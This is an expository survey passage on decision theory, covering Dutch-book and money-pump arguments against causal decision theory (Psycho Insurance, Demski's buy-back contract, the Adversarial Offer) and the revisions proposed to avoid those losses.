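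In both cases, a sophisticated causal decision theorist bets that the forecast was right. Neal explains that in Newcomb Insurance this leaves her $50 worse off than if she had made the opposite choice about the boxes and bet "wrong". Ahmed thinks this should embarrass her, because she defends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that a one-boxer could have done better given what was already in the boxes. On Weirich's account, Ahmed takes this defence to rely on the general principle that an option is irrational if the agent knows she would have been better off with some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the principle for one choice should also accept it for a series of choices, where CDT violates it. An evidential decision theorist who takes one box and bets "right" could also have had $50 more, but she never relied on the principle.

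Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only the choice she is making now. She controls a sequence of choices indirectly, by making each choice in turn, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about Newcomb Insurance, where she merely gains less than she might have. It is harder to accept in Psycho Insurance, where it would mean that she can rationally take a loss she foresees and could avoid. The complaint about better plans may also apply well beyond CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, given the assumptions about belief that such complaints rely on, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is open to a similar complaint.

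Schwarz shows that an agent may even do worse if she can fix both choices in advance. In a variant of Newcomb Insurance, she can also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. If she chooses one step at a time, she can take one box, bet "right", and collect $125. If she could commit to a whole plan, she could not settle on that one, because once she was sure of it, she would be sure that the box contained $100 and would rather take both boxes and bet "wrong" for $175. The only plan she could settle on is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which pays $75 on average.

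### Can the starting credence last?

The sure loss in Psycho Insurance requires q, the agent's probability that the forecast was "press", to be above 1/2. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz asks whether q is her probability before she deliberates or when she has finished. At the start, q could have any value. But because she trusts the predictor, q must stay close to her probability that she will press. If q is 0.7, she is about 70% sure that she will press, and as she makes up her mind q should move towards 1 or 0.

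Some philosophers would deny this. Frank Ramsey held that a person deliberating must not treat the acts she is considering as evidence about the past. On this view, she could keep q at 0.7 until she had pressed, then regain her trust in the predictor and bet. Ahmed argues against Ramsey's view in his chapter, and Schwarz also rejects it. In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz adds that we cannot simply stipulate what a rational agent believes about a choice she has yet to make. If CDT requires an act, and she knows that she will do what it requires, she should expect to perform that act.

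Schwarz then looks for resting points, which are states of mind that give her no reason to change her mind again. Suppose she is almost certain the predictor is right, and the predictor can foresee even how her indecision will end. Schwarz finds three apparent resting points. The table shows what she expects to receive in each, and what she thinks each act would bring if she simply chose it.

| State of mind | She expects | Pressing would bring | Leaving would bring |
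|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that she will press | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Sure that she will leave | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| Evenly undecided | $0 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

If she stays undecided, she is equally likely to press the button or leave it alone, and the predictor will have foreseen whichever she does. She loses $0.50 if she presses and wins $0.50 if she doesn't, so she expects to break even on average. If she instead chose either act outright, she would have to treat the two forecasts as equally likely, and would expect to lose $0.50 on average. So staying undecided looks better than choosing either act.

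Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that requires the best resting point. This version requires the agent to leave the button alone and then bet, whatever q was at the start, as does EDT. Another version, which Schwarz calls permissive, allows any ratifiable act. It appears to allow pressing, and therefore a sure loss.

Changing her beliefs as she deliberates does not by itself protect her. Suppose she deliberates in small steps, each time becoming slightly more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better. At q = 0.7, pressing looks better by $0.40, so she becomes more confident that she will press. At q = 0.9, it looks better by $0.80, and her reasoning leads her to the loss. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* raises this worry about Brian Skyrms's step-by-step model of deliberation, which can lead to a poor outcome when some resting points are better than others. Neal objects,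 in discussing Newcomb Insurance, that first impressions should not decide how deliberation ends, and probably would not. In a self-reinforcing decision, however, an agent who reasons in small steps can end up choosing whichever option she leaned toward at the start.

To avoid the loss, she has to compare the resting points, and it is not obvious that CDT justifies this. Schwarz ranks acts by their conditional expectation, the value the agent expects given that she chooses the act. The better resting point ranks higher because choosing it is better news about her situation, and under CDT she should disregard news of that kind in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz can reply that the ranking applies only to acts that have already passed the causal test. One-boxing fails that test, so she still takes both boxes. But the sure loss gives a causal decision theorist a reason to add such a rule, and Schwarz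 counts Psycho Insurance in its favour.

The same approach weakens the complaint about better plans. If she could fix both choices in advance, pressing and refusing the bet would look best to her only while she doubted that she would do it. Once she was sure she would, she would expect to lose $1 and would rather do nothing. But once she was sure of doing nothing, she would expect to win $1 by pressing and refusing the bet. On Schwarz's analysis, she can only remain undecided between pressing and leaving, and would take the bet in either case, so her plan agrees with her later choice about the bet.

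What she does can differ from what she planned if the predictor foresees her decisions but not how her indecision will end. She could then remain undecided between two plans that both refuse the bet, yet accept it once she has decided at the button. Schwarz does not think this is serious, because neither plan was ever the best one according to CDT.

### What she would have believed had she not pressed

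Schwarz also doubts that pressing is a resting point. An agent who is sure that she will press stays with that choice because she thinks that if she left the button alone, she would still bet and end up losing $1.50. But she is now sure that the forecast was "press". If she kept that belief after leaving the button alone, she would know that the forecast was wrong, refuse the bet, and finish with $0. That is better than losing $0.50, so she would have reason to change her mind.

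The question is what she would have believed if she had acted differently. Schwarz compares her with someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and is sure that the opaque box is empty. He finds it defensible to say that if this two-boxer had taken only the opaque box, she would still have believed it was empty. Suppose the two-boxer enjoys discovering that she was wrong, and values the experience at $2,000. If taking only the opaque box would have convinced her that it was full, she could have enjoyed opening it to find it empty, which is worth more to her than the $1,000 in the other box. Taking both boxes would then be wrong according to CDT.

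But a sophisticated agent is supposed to forecast what she would rationally do at the later stage. An agent who has just left the button alone has good evidence that the predictor expected this, so she should accept the bet. Schwarz sees the disagreement as an instance of a general problem with backward induction, which requires assumptions about what an agent would believe and do after a choice she had no good reason to make.

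The same doubt applies to the good resting point, leaving the button alone. An agent who is sure that she will leave it alone expects to win $0.50. If she had pressed instead, still believing that the forecast was "leave", she would have known that it was wrong, refused the bet, and won $1. Leaving would then not be a resting point either, and only indecision would remain, which is worth $0 on average. So a defender of CDT cannot use this doubt to rule out pressing while still recommending that she leave the button alone. If she would have taken the bet, both acts are resting points and the permissive version of CDT allows a sure loss. If she would have refused it, neither version of CDT endorses the losing choice or EDT's choice.

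### Losses that no starting credence prevents

Choosing the best resting point doesn't help the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-day pump, where he pays on Monday to avoid an offer on Tuesday. None of his options on Tuesday is ratifiable. Schwarz finds that if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, there is no stable state of indecision either, so the buyer has no resting point to choose. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* leaves open the proper response to such problems.

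It also does not help in the problem where an agent may pay $60 to swap the box she has taken, because swapping looks better whatever she believes about her own choice. Gallow shows that this is still true when the predictor is right only 80% of the time. The advantage of swapping shrinks from $40 to $10, and on average she still loses the $60 she paid.

A bookie who offered Psycho Insurance would need to choose his customers more carefully. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, he makes $0.50 from each customer who presses the button and bets, but loses an average of $0.30 to each one who bets without pressing it. He profits only if more than three in eight of the customers who bet also press. He loses money on average to causal decision theorists who start with q below 1/2 or who look for the best resting point.

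## Selling and buying back a bet on the gap between causal and conditional expectations

In 2020, the AI researcher Abram Demski described a scheme that, unlike Psycho Insurance, works whichever act the agent is inclined to choose. A bookie can add it to almost any decision in which an act's causal and conditional expectations differ. The agent is then certain to lose a small sum, as long as she thinks there is some chance that she will perform the act.

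### How the contract works

The act a has causal expectation U(a) and conditional expectation V(a), and W is the amount the agent actually gains from her decision. Just before she chooses, the bookie offers to sell her a contract for 2d dollars that pays nothing unless she does a. If U(a) is higher than V(a), as it is for buying a box in the Adversarial Offer, the contract pays her U(a) − W when she does a, or she pays the difference if W is larger than U(a). If V(a) is higher, as it is for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the contract pays W − U(a) instead.

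1. Before the choice, she still treats her act as evidence about the forecast, so she expects W to average V(a) if she does a. The contract is therefore worth P(a) × |U(a) − V(a)| to her. The bookie sets 2d below this figure, and she buys.
2. At the moment of choice, the bookie offers her d dollars to take the contract back. Each act now comes in two versions, one in which she sells the contract and one in which she keeps it.
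3. When she considers doing a, CDT tells her to expect W to average U(a). The contract is then worth U(a) − U(a) = 0, so she does better to sell.
4. When she considers any other act, the contract will pay nothing, so again she does better to sell.

She has paid 2d and received d, so she loses d whatever she does. The bookie needs to know only U(a), V(a) and P(a), all of which she also knows, and does not need to predict her act.

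An evidential decision theorist who did act a would keep the contract. She would still expect W to average V(a), so the contract would be worth the whole gap to her, which is more than 2d. She would sell only if she did a different act, so buying the contract was a reasonable gamble for her.

### An example with two boxes

Demski gives no figures for this scheme, so the calculation here applies it to the Adversarial Offer, with its $1 boxes, $3 prizes and a seller whose forecasts are right 75% of the time. Suppose the buyer is sure he will buy a box, and thinks he is equally likely to take either and the seller is equally likely to have forecast either. Buying box B1 then has a causal expectation of $0.50 and, as before, a conditional expectation of −$0.25.

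If he buys B1, the contract pays him $1.50 when the box is empty and costs him $1.50 when it is full. Before he chooses, it is worth

0.5 × (0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50) = $0.375.

He pays $0.20 for it. At the moment of choice, his causal expectations are as follows, leaving out the $0.20 he has already spent.

| | Keep the contract | Sell it for $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| Buy B2 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
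| Buy neither | $0 | $0.10 |

He sells, losing $0.10 on the contract. He may still finish ahead overall, because a quarter of the boxes that buyers choose contain $3. But he would certainly have had $0.10 more if he had made the same choice about the boxes and refused both of the bookie's offers.

The table also doesn't show how good the contract was. If he buys B1 and keeps the contract, he gets $0.50 whether the box is full or empty, because the contract makes up the difference. Subtracting the $0.20 he paid leaves a guaranteed profit of $0.30. Instead, he gives up that guarantee for $0.10 and takes a box that loses him $0.25 on average.

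Schwarz's objection to Psycho Insurance was that an agent's beliefs about her own act should change as she deliberates. In this example, it makes no difference if the buyer's beliefs change after he has bought the contract. Whatever he believes, one of the boxes is still worth at least $0.50 to him. Buying that box and selling the contract is therefore worth at least $0.60, while buying B1 and keeping the contract is worth exactly $0.50.

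### A buyer who expects the buy-back

A sophisticated buyer can escape by not buying the contract, just as he escaped the paid reversal that Oesterheld and Conitzer considered. The contract is worth $0.375 only to someone who will still hold it when the box is opened. If he knows he will sell it for $0.10, he has no reason to pay $0.20 for it.

An earlier version of the argument, Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), avoids this problem by having the bookie make the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first. It uses *Death in Damascus*. The man thinks he is equally likely to stay or flee and that Death has foreseen which. As he chooses, he may add a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. By CDT, his chance of survival is 1/2, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Once he has acted, he expects to die, so he accepts 0.5 in return for owing 3 if he survives.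 The two payments of 3 cancel, so he has lost 0.5. Refusing the side bet would not have seemed better to him, because he would have accepted the second offer anyway.

The same addition repairs the two-box example. Suppose the bookie will offer the buyer $0.10 at the moment of choice even if he has no contract to sell. If he accepts, he must pay the bookie whatever such a contract would have paid. He will accept, since at that moment the contract looks worthless to him. In advance, however, he values that deal at $0.10 − $0.375 = −$0.275, whereas buying the contract first and then selling it costs him only $0.10. So he buys it, although he knows the whole sequence and is free to refuse both offers. In general, he prefers to buy whenever P(a) × |U(a) − V(a)| is more than 2d, and the bookie has already set the price to satisfy that condition.

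### Bets that change the choice

A bet on an agent's own act can give her a reason to perform it, and then the bookie is no longer exploiting her original decision. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* showed how this could make the 2019 version fail. An agent can take a left-hand path, worth 0, or a right-hand path, worth −10. She would go right only if a cosmic ray hit her and disrupted her decision, and the hit would cost her another 1,000. Going right therefore has a causal expectation of about −10 and a conditional expectation of about −1,010. In the 2019 version, the causal bet comes first, so the bookie has to make going right attractive, perhaps with a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if she goes right unharmed. But going right is then her best option, so it no longer indicates that a ray has hit her, and the gap between the two expectations disappears.

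Demski answered by reversing the order. The bookie first sells her a bet that pays 2 units if she goes right and a ray has hit her. He charges a millionth of a unit. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the bet is worth about two millionths. As she chooses the left-hand path, he buys the bet back for a tenth of a millionth, since it cannot pay if she goes left. She has lost 0.9 millionths, and neither trade was large enough to change her route. The 2020 contract keeps this order.

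Even so, Demski has to assume that the contract leaves the overall probability of a unchanged when the versions with and without the sale are counted together. One reason to accept this is that the contract does not favour any act, since CDT values it at zero when the agent chooses. Demski also treats the assumption as part of the set-up, much as older money pumps assume a trader who can swap anything for anything. The bookie can make the bets smaller to reduce the risk that they affect the choice, although even a tiny bet could decide between two exactly tied acts. The boxes in the example are exactly tied, but selling the contract adds the same $0.10 to each.

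### Acts that happen only by accident

Alex Mennen objected that the scheme fails when the agent's uncertainty comes from random exploration. Many learning programs usually take the act that looks best, but occasionally take another at random to see what happens. Suppose b looks best to such an agent, but there is a small chance that exploration will make her do a. She buys a contract on a because of that chance. She then chooses to do b and sell the contract. If b goes ahead, she has lost d, but she knew all along that the contract would be worthless in that case. If exploration makes her do a instead, her decision to sell never takes effect, and she still holds the contract in the one case where it has value.

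Mennen considered letting the agent decide separately what to do with the contract if exploration occurs. The agent would keep it, because U(a) is the value of choosing a on purpose, and she can't infer from it what to expect if she does a by accident.

Demski answers that CDT is a theory about what agents should do, including agents who explore at random. Such an agent may not lose money, but CDT still recommends actions that would lose money. This complaint is much weaker than the original. A causal decision theorist can also describe the case differently, by treating her intention as the act and the random interference as part of her circumstances. She then never chooses a, so the bookie has nothing to exploit.

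### Agents who know what they will do

The buyer in the two-box example is instead uncertain because neither box stays attractive once he is confident of buying it. In other problems, an agent who follows CDT can work out what it recommends, and so should know what she will do. If she is sure that she will do a, learning that she has done it tells her nothing, so U(a) and V(a) are equal. If she is sure that she won't, the contract is worthless to her. V(a) is then also undefined on the usual calculation, because finding P(K | a) would require dividing by zero.

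This protects the standard two-boxer in Newcomb's problem. She and an evidential decision theorist expect the same payoff from two-boxing and disagree only about one-boxing, which she is certain she will not do. But this protection requires her to be very certain. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has a conditional expectation of $900,000, and even a small chance that she will one-box lets the bookie sell her a bet.

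| Her probability of one-boxing | Causal expectation of one-boxing | Value of the contract in advance | Her loss is just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180,000 | $72,000 | $36,000 |
| 1% | $108,000 | $7,920 | $3,960 |
| 0.1% | $100,800 | $799 | $400 |

The loss shrinks because the contract pays only if she does a, so its value in advance is the gap multiplied by P(a). The bookie cannot charge more than this, and he returns half of what he charges. In a classical Dutch book, any sure loss, however small, counts as a failure. Demski also considers a more lenient standard for agents with limited computing power, which would let them keep larger gaps for acts they are less likely to perform.

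Demski gives several replies to the claim that agents know what they will do. Real agents are seldom certain of it. Certainty also conflicts with CDT in *Death in Damascus*, because a man who was sure he would flee would prefer to stay. A defender who insists that agents always know their own acts must therefore give up what CDT is usually taken to say about that case. Demski adds that causal decision theorists themselves judge theories by the advice they give to imperfect agents. They often cite the Smoking Lesion against EDT, a case in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. It is hard to see how someone who reliably followed either theory could learn from her own choice whether she had the lesion.

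These replies show that the argument applies to many agents, but they do not extend it to acts with probability zero, for which Demski offers a weaker result. The bookie pays the agent to accept a contract that, according to CDT, would be bad for her if she did a, and later offers to cancel it for a larger sum. According to CDT, doing a after cancelling the contract is better than doing a with the contract in place, although cancelling guarantees her a loss. But she can choose some other act and keep the bookie's money, and she does.

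### Beliefs and choices

Another objection is that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for forming beliefs. The buyer in the example believes throughout that whichever box he buys will probably be empty, so it may seem odd that he would value the contract at nothing.

Demski replies that selling the contract is part of the choice. A bet that the agent makes beforehand is a separate decision, and she can use her ordinary probabilities for it. When she accepts or refuses a bet together with an act, CDT evaluates the two together, holding the circumstances fixed. The buyer can choose as CDT recommends without believing that B1 is as likely to be full as empty if he buys it.

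This answer is convincing, but it makes the timing of the sale crucial. The buyer values the contract at $0.375 just before he chooses and at $0.75 just after he has bought B1, so he would refuse to sell it for $0.10 at either time. The bookie can get it for $0.10 only by making the sale part of the same act as buying the box.

A defender of CDT might say that the buyer has by then learned which box he is buying, and may reasonably change his mind about the contract. Demski answers that considering an act is not the same as learning that one will do it, and that the buyer makes no new observation between the two offers. Even if he did learn something, he would sell the contract whatever he learned, and an agent who knows in advance that he will want to get rid of a bet in every case should not buy it.

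### Why the two expectations should agree

The contract exploits only the difference between U(a) and V(a), so the bookie has nothing to sell if the two are equal for every act the agent might perform. Demski concludes that they should be equal, and presents the scheme as a formal version of a simpler argument by Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that an agent who chooses a can expect the results that usually follow that choice, so it is unclear why any other expectation should guide her.

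Agents who accept this conclusion would have to give up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, at least when they are not certain what they will do. But Demski does not conclude that EDT is better. Demski uses "CDT" for any theory that ranks acts by what would happen if the agent performed them, whether or not physical causes determine this. Such a theory can satisfy the requirement if its expectations match the conditional ones, and it may still do better than EDT in cases where calculating directly from conditional probabilities goes wrong.

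Demski's example is *Troll Bridge*, a problem whose results Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gains 10 if she crosses a bridge safely and 0 if she stays where she is. If she crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and she loses 10. The agent follows EDT and is certain of anything she can prove. To keep her conditional expectations defined, she also performs any act to which she gives probability zero. The troll counts this rule as a bad reason to cross. She can then reason as follows.

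1. Suppose I could prove that crossing would cost me 10. I would then expect to do better by staying.
2. If I crossed anyway, it could only be because of the special rule, so the troll would blow up the bridge and I would lose 10.
3. So if I can prove that crossing would cost me 10, it really would.

According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a suitable system of logic can prove a statement if it can prove that the statement is true provided that it is provable. The agent can therefore prove that she would lose 10 by crossing, so she stays where she is, even if she thinks the special rule will almost certainly never apply. She would still refuse to cross if she stood to lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion. But if she had crossed because it looked worthwhile, she would have gained 10.

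In a follow-up, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski explains how an agent could satisfy the bookie's test and still cross. The agent does not calculate her causal expectations, about what would happen if she crossed, from her conditional ones, or the reverse. Suppose both put the value of crossing at 10. If she imagines having a proof that crossing is bad, her conditional expectation in that case falls to −10, but her causal expectation may stay at 10. She could then still cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The second step of the argument fails, so she never finds the proof, and her two expectations remain equal. They differ only in the imagined case, which never arises, so no bookie can exploit the difference.

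Demski has not yet worked out a theory that would produce this agreement, and experience alone may not produce it. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. She starts with the usual causal belief that taking both boxes always pays $1 more. One day she takes only the opaque box as an experiment, finds $10, and concludes that both boxes would have paid her $11. On days when she takes both and gets $1, she concludes that the opaque box alone would have paid her nothing. She never sees the result of the choice she did not make, so she may never correct either belief.

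## Changes to causal decision theory meant to stop the losses

Causal decision theorists who take the Adversarial Offer seriously can look for a version of CDT that recommends declining the boxes there but still taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This version should rule out both taking a box on Tuesday and paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer.

### Requiring a ratifiable choice

One proposal allows only ratifiable options, which are those the agent still ranks best once he is sure he will choose them. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In the Adversarial Offer, no option is ratifiable, because once the buyer is sure he will choose one, he prefers another.

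A strict version of the rule therefore forbids every option he has on Tuesday, so on Monday he can't predict his choice by asking what would be rational. A looser version applies only when some option is ratifiable, and otherwise he follows ordinary CDT. Under that version he buys a box on Tuesday, so he pays on Monday as before.

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood argues against the strict version using Egan's button, which kills all psychopaths. The agent would like them dead unless he is one, and he is almost sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Deciding to press convinces him that pressing would kill him, and deciding not to press convinces him that it would be safe. Neither option is ratifiable, but Wedgwood thinks the agent clearly should not press. If so, an option can be rational without being ratifiable, and declining the boxes might be another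 example.

### Tossing a coin

The buyer does have a ratifiable option if he can choose at random in a way the seller cannot foresee. Suppose he tosses a coin to decide which box to buy, and she can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. Suppose also that she never forecasts that he will decline, because she knows he follows CDT. She then puts $3 in exactly one box, and the coin picks that box half the time. On average he gains

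1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

If he is sure he will toss the coin and thinks she is equally likely to have filled either box, then picking a box himself is worth $0.50 to him, the same as tossing the coin, and declining is worth $0. No option looks better than tossing the coin, so tossing it is ratifiable. On Monday he expects to profit the next day, so he refuses to pay the $0.20.

Ordinary CDT, however, never gives the buyer a positive reason to toss the coin. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, he will consider it only when he is indifferent between the boxes. The causal expectation of tossing is the average of the two boxes' expectations, so it never exceeds the higher one. Even when indifferent, he may settle the tie by a fixed rule that the seller can foresee. If B1 always contains an extra cent, a buyer who thinks the seller is equally likely to have put the $3 in either box will take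 B1 rather than toss the coin.

The seller can also respond to the coin, for example by leaving both boxes empty whenever she foresees a toss. A buyer who tosses the coin then usually pays $1 for nothing. Once he is sure he will toss it, he would rather decline, so he again has no ratifiable option. But this does not guarantee her a sale, because a buyer who suspects that she has foreseen a toss may think both boxes are empty and keep his dollar. Under CDT he can do this only if he thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that both are empty. Otherwise, one of the boxes must have more than a 1/3 chance of containing $3, which makes it worth more than its $1 price.

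The seller does better if she can watch for the coin toss and empty both boxes when it happens. Tossing the coin then causes the money to disappear, so its causal expectation is about −$1 and the buyer never chooses it. That leaves him with the original three options, and he either buys a box and loses $0.25 on average or pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid buying one. A coin toss is easy to see, but to detect a random choice made in the buyer's head, she might need to recognise the brain activity of someone reciting a counting rhyme. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this no less realistic than predicting an ordinary choice.

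They also describe a scheme in which the seller doesn't need to observe the toss. She leaves both boxes empty if she foresees a toss, but raises the prize to make up for the buyer's suspicion that she has done so. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she foresaw one, at least one box still has a 25% chance of containing the prize, so any prize above $4 tempts him to buy. A seller who is right 90% of the time can offer $4.20 and pay out at most $0.42 on average for each $1 she takes.

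Randomising also fails to protect the agent if the predictor can reproduce the agent's random choices. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a predictor who simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take. If the agent and the simulation randomise independently, they pick different boxes half the time, and the agent gains $0.50 on average after paying $1 for a box. If their random choices always match, the agent always gets an empty box and loses the $1.

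A defender of ratifiability could insist that the buyer must be able to hide even that he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well deny that problems like Newcomb's can arise, and they want a theory that also works for agents who are somewhat predictable.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Another approach builds on Brian Skyrms's step-by-step model of deliberation, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have defended versions of it. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes the process in four steps:

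1. Work out the causal expectation of each option.
2. Become more confident of choosing the option that looks best.
3. Adjust the probabilities of the possible forecasts to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends the idea behind the middle steps, that learning what prizes are on offer can rationally change how likely an agent thinks she is to perform an act, and therefore what she thinks a reliable predictor has forecast.

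Suppose the buyer starts out 60% sure that he will take B1. He thinks the seller is more likely to have forecast B1, so B2 looks better, and he becomes more confident that he will take B2. Once he thinks he is more likely to take B2, B1 looks better. If he adjusts his beliefs in small enough steps, he settles at 50% for each box. Declining always looks worse than one of the boxes, so the probability that he declines falls to zero. He then thinks the seller is equally likely to have filled either box, and each is worth $0.50 to him.

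The buyer still has to take one box or the other. Arntzenius treats the resting point as a mixed decision, here a decision to take each box with probability 1/2. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, shows that this works only against some predictors. If the seller can foresee the probabilities but not the final pick, the pick is as unpredictable to her as a coin toss, and the buyer gains $0.50 on average. If she foresees the final pick 75% of the time, the mixed decision is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, although each box on its own still looks worth $0.50.

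A mixture of two options can be worth less than either. Plommer explains this with a bet about two pets, Tom and Tim, who are brothers and so are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. An even-odds bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But someone who must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat, and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, is sure to lose. Averaging the values of the two bets gives the wrong answer because Tom's species determines the bet and also reveals Tim's species. Similarly, the box the buyer finally picks is usually the one the seller left empty. The buyer would rather choose a box outright than carry out the mixed decision, so the mixed decision is not ratifiable either.

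An outside observer takes this connection into account and so still expects a buyer at the resting point to lose $0.25 on average. On Monday, the buyer agrees with the observer about what will happen on Tuesday, so he pays the $0.20.

Whether anyone could foresee such picks is partly an empirical question. For Newcomb Insurance, Neal describes how a predictor could collect data on people who face the offer, and change the payoffs if the predictions were too inaccurate for the scheme to work. People might choose differently under the new payoffs, so the predictor would then have to collect new data. The process might never produce predictions better than chance.

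### Choosing what one will regret

According to Arntzenius, nobody who chooses rationally can know in advance that regret will follow. Joyce holds that she may rationally choose what she knows she will regret, if her beliefs have settled first. By then she has used all the evidence she can get from deliberating. Her choice gives her more evidence, but too late to use, and she would have regretted the alternative too. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's proposal after rejecting mixed decisions.

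This is reasonable in *Death in Damascus*, where the man has only two cities to choose from and expects to meet Death in whichever he picks. It is less convincing in the Adversarial Offer, because the buyer can decline without losing anything. Joyce could answer that the buyer would regret declining too, since the seller probably fills both boxes when she expects no sale. But a buyer who declines only misses a profit, while one who buys an empty box loses money.

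A buyer at the resting point also sees no reason to pay for a way of choosing that the seller cannot predict. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine waiting until the man in Damascus has settled his beliefs and then offering him a truly random coin for $1. Using it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of escaping Death, but by his causal expectations he already has about that chance in either city, so he sees no reason to buy it. Likewise, the buyer of boxes would not pay $0.05 for an unpredictable coin, although buying and using it would turn an average loss of $0.25 into an average gain of $0.45.

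Solomon defends being indifferent to such a coin when it is free. Death's book already names one of the cities, so the man's chance of dying in Aleppo is either 0 or 1, and the coin replaces that chance with 1/2. Solomon thinks the coin is as likely to increase the man's risk as to reduce it. That is true only if the man ignores the evidence that choosing Aleppo would give him about which city the book names, which an evidential decision theorist would not do.

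### Following a policy

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a rule they call policy-CDT, under which the buyer chooses a whole policy at once and follows it, as a resolute agent would. In the two-day version, he can either pay on Monday or refuse and then buy B1, B2 or nothing. Refusing and then buying nothing leaves him $0.20 better off than paying, whatever the boxes contain, so he does not pay.

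A causal decision theorist who follows this rule still buys a box. The seller has already made her forecast by Monday, so he treats it as fixed when he compares policies, and buying one of the boxes has a causal expectation of at least $0.50. He avoids the certain loss of $0.20 but loses $0.25 on average. The rule makes no difference to the one-day offer, where he makes only one choice.

He would do better to choose his policy before the seller makes her forecast on Sunday. His policy could then influence the forecast, and buying nothing would be worth $0, compared with −$0.25 for buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a version of the rule that might allow this, under which an agent should follow the policy she would have committed to before her first choice in the problem. But an unimportant earlier choice can then change what she should do. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides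 whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Before Thursday's choice, committing to one-boxing would still cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so under this rule she should take one box. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first choice would come after the scan, and she should take both. A causal decision theorist may find it unacceptable for the peppermint decision to affect how many boxes she should take.

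The rule also has trouble when two people make the choices. Suppose the buyer and his wife share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow ordinary CDT. On Monday, she pays $0.20 to stop him from buying a box on Tuesday. The couple lose as much as a single buyer would, but each of them makes only one choice, so telling them to stick to their own earlier policies does not help. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear what policy-CDT should recommend here. Solomon mentions Gerard Rothfus's 2022 plan-based version of CDT, which may avoid the similar loss in Spencer's Two Rooms.

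### Assuming the worst

Ordinary CDT requires the buyer to have a single probability for each forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might instead consider a range of probabilities, including some on which B1 is probably empty and others on which B2 is. He then values each option using the probabilities that are worst for it and chooses the option with the highest value.

Suppose he thinks that the chance of a given box being full is somewhere between 25% and 75%. In the worst case a box is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and declining is worth $0, so he declines on Tuesday. On Monday he foresees this and keeps his $0.20. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are, so its worst case is also $1,000 better, and he takes both. If he knows that exactly one box is full, the rule also gives him a reason to choose a box by tossing an unpredictable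 coin, because that is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 even in the worst case.

How well this protects him depends on the width of the range. He refuses a box only if his range includes a chance below 1/3 that it is full. If the range runs from 40% to 60%, the worst-case value of a box is 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, and he buys one. The range from 25% to 75% works because its lower end matches the chance that a box is full given that he buys it. A causal decision theorist needs another reason to choose that range, since under CDT he cannot treat his choice as evidence about the forecast.

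The rule can also make him too cautious when he isn't facing a predictor. Suppose a stranger has hidden $3 in one of two boxes and will sell him either for $1. If he has no idea which box is full, he might again use a range from 25% to 75%, and without a coin to toss he would refuse both. Some philosophers argue that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, where one wins exactly when the other loses. Seamus Bradley argues that an agent with a range of probabilities doesn't have to, and that being free to refuse both protects him from some Dutch books.

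### Disliking risk

Solomon explains the appeal of the safe envelope in the Frustrater as a dislike of risk, and shows that a causal decision theorist can share it. The proposal uses a theory by Lara Buchak that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If p is the chance that a box in the Adversarial Offer is full, buying it is worth

−$1 + r(p) × $3,

where r(p) is the reduced weight. Solomon uses r(p) = p² as an example. With a 50% chance of finding $3, a box is then worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25. The buyer declines on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday.

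He still buys if he has other beliefs. If he thinks B2 is 60% likely to be full, for example, it is worth −$1 + 0.36 × $3 = $0.08 to him. Deliberation doesn't help much either, because the more confident he becomes that he will decline, the more likely he thinks it is that both boxes are full. If the seller's mistakes are split equally between the two wrong forecasts, he settles on only about a 5% probability of declining, whereas Solomon's agent in the Frustrater ends up about 85% sure of taking the envelope. A better predictor can also profit by raising the prize. If the seller is right 90% of the time and offers $5, a box with a 50% chance of being full is worth −$1 + 0.25 × $5 = $0.25 to him, while she pays out only $0.50 on average.

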